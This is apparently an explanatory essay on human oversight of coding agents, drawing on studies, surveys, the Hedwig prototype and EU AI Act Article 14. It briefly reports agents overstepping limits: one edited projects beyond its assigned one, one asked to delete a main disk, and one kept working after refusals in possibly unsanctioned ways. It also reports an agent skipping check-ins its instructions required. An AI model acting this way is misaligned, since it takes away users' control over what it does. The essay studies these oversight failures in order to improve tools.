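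Some errors are hard to catch because the person hasn't decided what they want. Three participants noticed that the aquarium's prices changed from day to day, but they disagreed about whether to use the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. The agent had also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay less. In the recipe task, one of the same three participants noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes but decided that five was probably good enough.

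More detail about the agent's actions doesn't settle questions like these, but a list of its assumptions can at least prompt people to ask them. Participants in the second study praised the specification for this and for showing what the agent had failed to find. But several wanted to change an assumption and have the agent redo the work, which the test interface didn't allow.

The correct answer in the database job doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so the user's difficulty would be not knowing it. If they had forgotten which file was live, a list of assumptions would help only if it prompted them to check.

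### Watching live and reviewing afterwards

Only some of these results are about watching an agent at work:

| Study | When people checked the work |
|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, first study | While the agent was running, and after it finished |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second and third studies | Afterwards |
| Tang and colleagues, 2025 | During a recording they could pause or skip |
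| Dissanayake and colleagues | After the agent had written the code, with the chance to ask for changes |
| Wu and colleagues | After watching a replay of the run |
| Zhang and colleagues | Afterwards |
| Yan and colleagues, multiple-choice questions | Afterwards, using excerpts |

None of these studies compared a group that watched a run live with a group that reviewed the same run later, so they don't show which approach catches more errors. The strongest evidence on coding, from the Python study, is only about checking finished code.

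*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise agents while they run, because checking outputs alone can't reliably catch their errors. In the graph study, participants who looked only at the output made 1 correct judgement in 10, which fits the claim about checking outputs. But the participants who did better examined the process after the agent had finished. The weakness of checking only the output is therefore a reason to keep a good record of the process, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone has to watch live.

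Catching errors by watching live also depends on luck. Only two participants in the first Magentic-UI study noticed the agent's assumption about where the family lived. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be looking at the right moment. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely monitored their agents in real time, so they would miss many such moments.

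A live view can let people correct an error earlier, which could save most of the hour in the database job. Reviewing afterwards gives them time to compare sources without new output arriving every few seconds. People could use the same log for both.

### From web tasks to code

The numbers from the web studies shouldn't be applied directly to coding. A typical run in the collection of web tasks had 12 steps, while one turn by a coding agent can have hundreds. Participants in the third Magentic-UI study could also redo much of a task in their own browser, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect this reduced the measured difference between the two interfaces. Someone reviewing a coding agent's changes to 30 files can't redo all the work in five minutes.

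Other differences favour programmers. They can search a log for a file name, compare versions line by line and run the program. They often know their own project well, whereas participants in these studies usually saw each task for the first time. But participants knew that their main task was to check, and several said they would put in less effort in everyday life.

The misplaced confidence seems to carry over to coding, because it also appeared in the Python study. There it came from passing checks rather than a sensible-looking series of web pages. One participant said they assumed the solution was correct when the examples and the automatic checks both passed. This may be a bigger problem in coding than on the web, because test results look objective and coding agents produce them all the time.

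Successful participants in the Python study usually chose a test that would give a different result if the code were wrong. For the refund function, that meant trying a refund. The equivalent test for the database job is to start the application and check which settings it loads.

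## The case for and against visible, interruptible work as the default

People miss many errors even when checking is their main task, so it isn't obvious that a coding tool should go to the trouble of letting them watch and interrupt. The argument for doing so by default has five premises:

1. Agents go wrong in ways that matter before they finish.
2. Correcting a mistake early is cheaper than correcting it late.
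3. A user who can look will look.
4. A user who looks will notice the mistake.
5. A user who notices the mistake can put it right.

Access can change a job's outcome only if all five conditions hold for that job. The default matters because many people keep it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, June 2026) reports an interview with a developer who used the agent's default mode and had "not messed around with the configurations too much".

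### Agents go wrong in ways that matter before they finish

Many mid-turn mistakes do no harm. The agent in the database job fixes its failed queries by itself, and a user who stepped in at every failed test would mostly slow it down. A mistake that the agent repairs before it finishes wastes little except computer time.

That reasoning fails when an action is hard to undo, or when later work depends on an early mistake. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permissions they give agents. One asked an agent to change a single project but gave it access to the whole workspace, and it changed other projects too. Another described an agent asking to delete the C drive, usually a Windows computer's main disk. Irreversible actions made up only about 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, but an agent can carry a wrong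 assumption through 30 files even when every edit is reversible.

Agents also work fast. According to a post that Willison (2026) quoted in March, a person can add only so many small mistakes to a project in a day, but a group of agents has no such limit, so harmless mistakes pile up and the owner notices too late. This surely happens in some projects, but it is much less clear how often it happens in ordinary ones, because the largest study of agents' failures started from cases that a developer had noticed.

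### Correcting a mistake early is cheaper

If the user corrects the agent two minutes into the first test run, they avoid 45 minutes of commands. But a user who works on another project while those commands run loses little of their own time. Most turns are also so short that starting again takes almost no time.

Reviewing the code is the bigger burden on the user. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to reread the code after each fix, because the agent might have changed several places, sometimes unnecessarily. Someone who noticed the wrong configuration file only at the end of the database job might review 30 files, ask for a correction and then review many of them again, whereas an early correction would leave only one review.

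People seem to want a chance to correct the work before it is finished. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 81% of 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end. However, people might prefer checkpoints even if these take up more of their time than they save.

### A user who can look will look

Judging by what developers say they do, this is the weakest premise. Dhanorkar and colleagues held their 17 interviews in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and 12 used agents every day. Their oversight took four forms:

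- **A priori control** comes before the task. The developer limits what the agent may do and writes standing instructions for it. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete.
- **Co-planning** means agreeing on an approach with the agent before it starts, often by drafting a plan and splitting the task into small pieces.
- **Real-time monitoring** means following the agent's actions or reasoning as it works, and stepping in if necessary.
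- **Post hoc review** means checking the finished work, for example by comparing versions of the code or running tests.

The developers talked most about reviewing an agent's work afterward and rarely watched it in real time. Most never deliberately read its reasoning, and those who looked at a log only skimmed it. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers gave their agents small tasks, which left little to watch. If so, the interviews are a poor guide to the database job. Developers might pay more attention during an hour-long run, or they might leave it unattended.

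Salerno and colleagues have more recent evidence. They held their interviews between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions and oversight. Respondents could choose more than one approach:

| How respondents oversee agents | Share |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
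| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |

The 69.2% can be reconciled with the earlier interviews because respondents were reporting whether they use an approach, not how often. Claude Code users interrupted between 5% and 9% of turns, so someone could truthfully choose the first answer and still interrupt almost none of their turns. Only about a quarter watched which files the agent read. This habit would help most in the database job, and users defended it when Claude Code 2.1.20 hid the file names.

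People don't always read permission requests, even when the tool stops to ask. In the survey, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". These answers are self-reported, so they probably overstate how careful people are.

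The premise is more plausible if it means that people look when the work matters. About 70% of respondents paid closer attention when the work was important or risky, and 77% checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. People who never watch live can also review a record later. When Salerno and colleagues asked what people wanted from their tools, 57.9% chose lasting information or audit logs, slightly more than chose finer control over permissions.

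### A user who looks will notice the mistake

The experiments on finding errors are discouraging. Participants in the Python study fixed 39% of the silent defects, and people using Magentic-UI identified about half of the wrong answers whichever interface they used. They were often confident when they were wrong, so a display could even do harm by giving people a false sense that they had supervised the agent.

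The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on four shortcuts when reviewing finished work. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent when the subject was new to them. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

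The database job could pass all four of these checks, because the plan is sensible, the tests pass, the summary reads well, and the user may not know the new library.

But what people notice depends on what they see and what they already know. A project's owner can recognise a wrong file name much more easily than a study participant can find a defect in unfamiliar code. A better view of the process also helped people in the graph study. A user who sees nothing until the end cannot notice a mistake early.

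### A user who notices the mistake can put it right

One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent "doesn't get back on track" after a correction, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. This fits InterruptBench, where the best model completed only about 54% of the tasks that the user revised midway.

Refusing a request can fail too. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several of Codex's requests while debugging with it. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. The agent may not have broken any rule, because a refusal blocks one action and the user may want to rule out a whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users do either, so that a user can say "you may not read my password file" or "do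 not try anything that needs my password".

This evidence counts mostly against steering an agent, and less against stopping it. The developer who gave up on redirecting the agent fixed the problem by restarting it, which is possible only if the tool lets people stop a run. The interviews and the models in InterruptBench date from 2025, so steering may have become more reliable since.

### When watching is worth the time

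A simple test combines the premises. Watching an agent pays when

*p* × *d* × *r* × *S* > *A*

Here *p* is the chance that the agent makes a mistake that matters, *d* is the chance that a watching user notices it, and *r* is the chance that they then correct it successfully. *S* is how many minutes the correction saves compared with finding the mistake later, and *A* is how many minutes of attention watching takes.

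As an illustration, suppose *p* is 0.2, *d* is 0.5, *r* is 0.8 and *S* is 40. The average gain is 3.2 minutes, so five minutes of watching would not be worthwhile. To break even, the user would have to notice 78% of mistakes instead of half. If *S* is 300, perhaps because someone would have to rebuild lost data, the average gain is 24 minutes and watching is clearly worthwhile.

*S* should count only the user's own minutes. The test leaves out false alarms, in which the user stops an agent that was working well, and anything the user learns about the project by watching.

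What it measures is the value of constant watching, which is a different thing from being able to look or stop. A view that nobody opens takes up no attention. Suppose a user has ten jobs, one of which could cost 300 minutes and the other nine 40 minutes each:

| What the user watches | Average minutes saved | Minutes of attention | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten jobs | 52.8 | 50 | 2.8 |
| Only the riskiest job | 24 | 5 | 19 |
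| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the user can tell which job is riskiest, watching only that one is by far the best choice. The tool usually can't identify the riskiest job in advance, so it has to make every job visible and interruptible to give the user that choice.

A quick look can be worthwhile in the ordinary jobs too. With the same values of *p*, *r* and *S*, the break-even point for spending ten seconds on a list of file names is catching about one mistake in 38.

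Being able to see and interrupt an agent's work doesn't require the five minutes of attention, but it does have drawbacks. Developers have to build and maintain this access, it takes up screen space, and a careless key press can stop a migration halfway.

### Delegating everything and reviewing the result

Some developers would rather not be involved while the agent works. *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* describes this as letting people decide why the software should exist and leaving the "how" to agents. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, went further, saying that he no longer prompts Claude but writes loops that prompt it and work out what to do (quoted in Ronacher's *The Coming Loop*, 2026, and Osmani's *Loop Engineering*).

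Ronacher explains that in such loops, a machine usually takes a task from a queue, attempts it and stops. The harness then decides whether the task is finished. If it isn't, the harness may continue the session, add a message, start a fresh session or pass the task to another machine. The end of a turn therefore no longer returns the work to a person, which removes the one moment when even an inattentive user would normally have looked at it.

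The case for delegation is strong when the agent works in a sandbox on something the user could throw away. The worst outcome is then a wasted run, and watching would use up the time the agent was supposed to save. One of the developers interviewed in 2025 let agents "run wild" on prototypes for this reason. Another thought people could stop reading code altogether if they took full responsibility for the test cases and the tests captured exactly what the software should do.

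The database job fails this demanding condition because its tests load the wrong file. Limits that the user sets in advance may also protect less than they seem to. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it. Participants had mostly chosen "ask me" as their rule, and they then approved most of the actions that went too far.

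In *Own the Outer Loop*, Osmani (2026) argues that engineers stay accountable for the work they delegate to agents, so one of them has to be able to justify each change and say what damage a mistake would do. An engineer can do this without watching the work live, but needs a good record of it. Someone running many unattended loops also needs a reliable way to stop them.

### Close control in short cycles

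Other developers give the agent small tasks and check each one. "I read every single line. I approve every single line," one developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues. The developer worked on software that was part of a larger system and had to be able to explain it to coworkers whose decisions depended on it.

Live monitoring matters less when tasks are small. If the agent changes one function and stops, a mistake has little time to spread before the next check a minute or two later. In the database job, the user could first ask the agent to switch the connection settings and start the application. The application would still load the old settings, so the user would discover the wrong file before the agent changed the other 29.

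Working in short, visible steps takes up the user's time. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that having to click something every ten seconds would defeat the point of being faster. Splitting up the work also doesn't shorten a 12-minute test suite, so the user still needs a way to see and stop that command.

### An agent that learns when to ask

In May 2026, Shukla and colleagues presented Hedwig, a prototype coding agent that tries to ask for approval only when the developer would want it to. They had first surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at important milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

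The prototype distinguishes hard constraints, such as never writing to a certain folder, from softer guidance, such as reusing existing code where possible. Ordinary software enforces the constraints, so they hold whatever the model outputs. The model receives guidance as text when that guidance is relevant to the task.

For other actions, Hedwig calculates a score using logistic regression, a standard statistical method:

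*score* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₃*x*₁₃))

Each *x* is one of 13 features of the proposed action, such as the size of the change, how much else it could affect, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. Each *w* is the weight of that feature, and *b* is a constant. The software adjusts the weights after every decision the developer makes. In the demonstration, an action scoring above 0.90 goes ahead silently. If the score is between 0.20 and 0.90, the action goes ahead but appears in a summary for the developer to inspect. If it is below 0.20, the agent stops and asks.

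Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small programming tasks involving 11 file changes. They invented a cautious developer and a permissive one, trained Hedwig on 20 made-up decisions by each, and gave Claude Code the same preferences as written instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 judged which changes each developer would want to approve.

| Developer and tool | Check-ins | Wanted check-ins that happened | Unwanted check-ins |
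|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, Hedwig | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Cautious, Claude Code | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Permissive, Hedwig | 4 | None wanted | 4 |
| Permissive, Claude Code | 0 | None wanted | 0 |

Claude Code didn't ask about two changes to the inputs that functions accept, although its instructions explicitly told it to ask first. Hedwig flagged both changes but interrupted the permissive developer four times unnecessarily. The comparison used one run per condition and no real users. It excluded Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts because they don't depend on the developer's preferences. The comparison shows that Hedwig's design can work, but not that it would help developers catch more mistakes.

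The idea is promising for the database job because the made-up cautious developer refused every change to configuration. A Hedwig trained on those decisions might well ask before editing `config/database.yml`, and the user would see the file name at minute 3 without 38 other prompts around it.

Hedwig learns from approvals, but people often approve without thinking. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline, so a tool shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. If a tired developer keeps approving requests, Hedwig could learn to ask less often just as the developer has stopped checking. Hedwig also doesn't yet consider whether an action is reversible, which Salerno and colleagues want permission prompts to show.

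### Whether agents wear down the skills that oversight needs

In August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi made a more pessimistic argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more an automated system does, the less its operator practises, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails and they have to take over.

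Applied to coding agents, the argument is that developers who write less of the code understand less of it, become worse at spotting faults, and approve more work without checking it. If a company then trains its models on those approvals, training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which encourage people to check even less.

Parts of this match what developers report. One developer interviewed in 2025 spent a long time on a font size because they hadn't written the code, and 12 of the 21 respondents in Shukla and colleagues' survey worried about losing their understanding of their own projects. But most of the evidence that people lose skills comes from studies of other kinds of work, including one of brain activity during essay writing. For the last step, the paper raises the possibility that careless approvals lead to worse models, but doesn't show that this has happened.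 The paper also draws on the 2025 interviews, which Passi helped to analyse, so the two sources aren't fully independent.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent acts and relies on a person to authorise each step. They partly agree that better displays would help, but doubt that a display can relieve tiredness or replace lost expertise. They also reject the idea that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary, partly because training relies on human feedback that may be getting worse.

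If they are right, making work visible is not enough, because people lose their skills when they passively watch an agent. Their remedies require more effort from the user. A developer could write down their own answer before seeing the agent's, do some tasks without AI, or take turns with a colleague. An employer could also plant errors in the agent's work to see whether reviewers find them.

Planted errors look particularly promising for coding. Participants in the Python study fixed more silent defects after learning how they had done on the first ones, although practice may explain some of the improvement. The database job's owner might read file names more carefully if a reviewer had recently pointed out one they had missed. The paper acknowledges that such tests are also a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results.

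### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has a rule on human oversight, but it applies only to high-risk systems. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- monitor the system's operation properly, including to detect and deal with anomalies
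- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them this year, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, they now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out.

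Most coding agents will fall outside Article 14 even then. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), a system can be high-risk in two ways. Either it is a regulated product, such as a toy, or a safety component of one, or its intended purpose is one of the uses the Act lists. Those uses fall into eight areas, which are set out in Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*. They include education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, but not software development.

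Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends more on its intended purpose than on its technology. A general coding agent probably doesn't become high-risk by helping to write a program that ranks job applicants, although the finished program may well be. A similar agent sold specifically to assess employees would be more likely to count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires that people be able to monitor and stop the systems it covers, but it doesn't require constant watching. It also requires that a stopped system be able to halt in a safe state, which is more than many coding tools offer. If pressing Esc during the database job left a MySQL table with half the customer names copied, the agent would have halted, but it would be hard to call that state safe.
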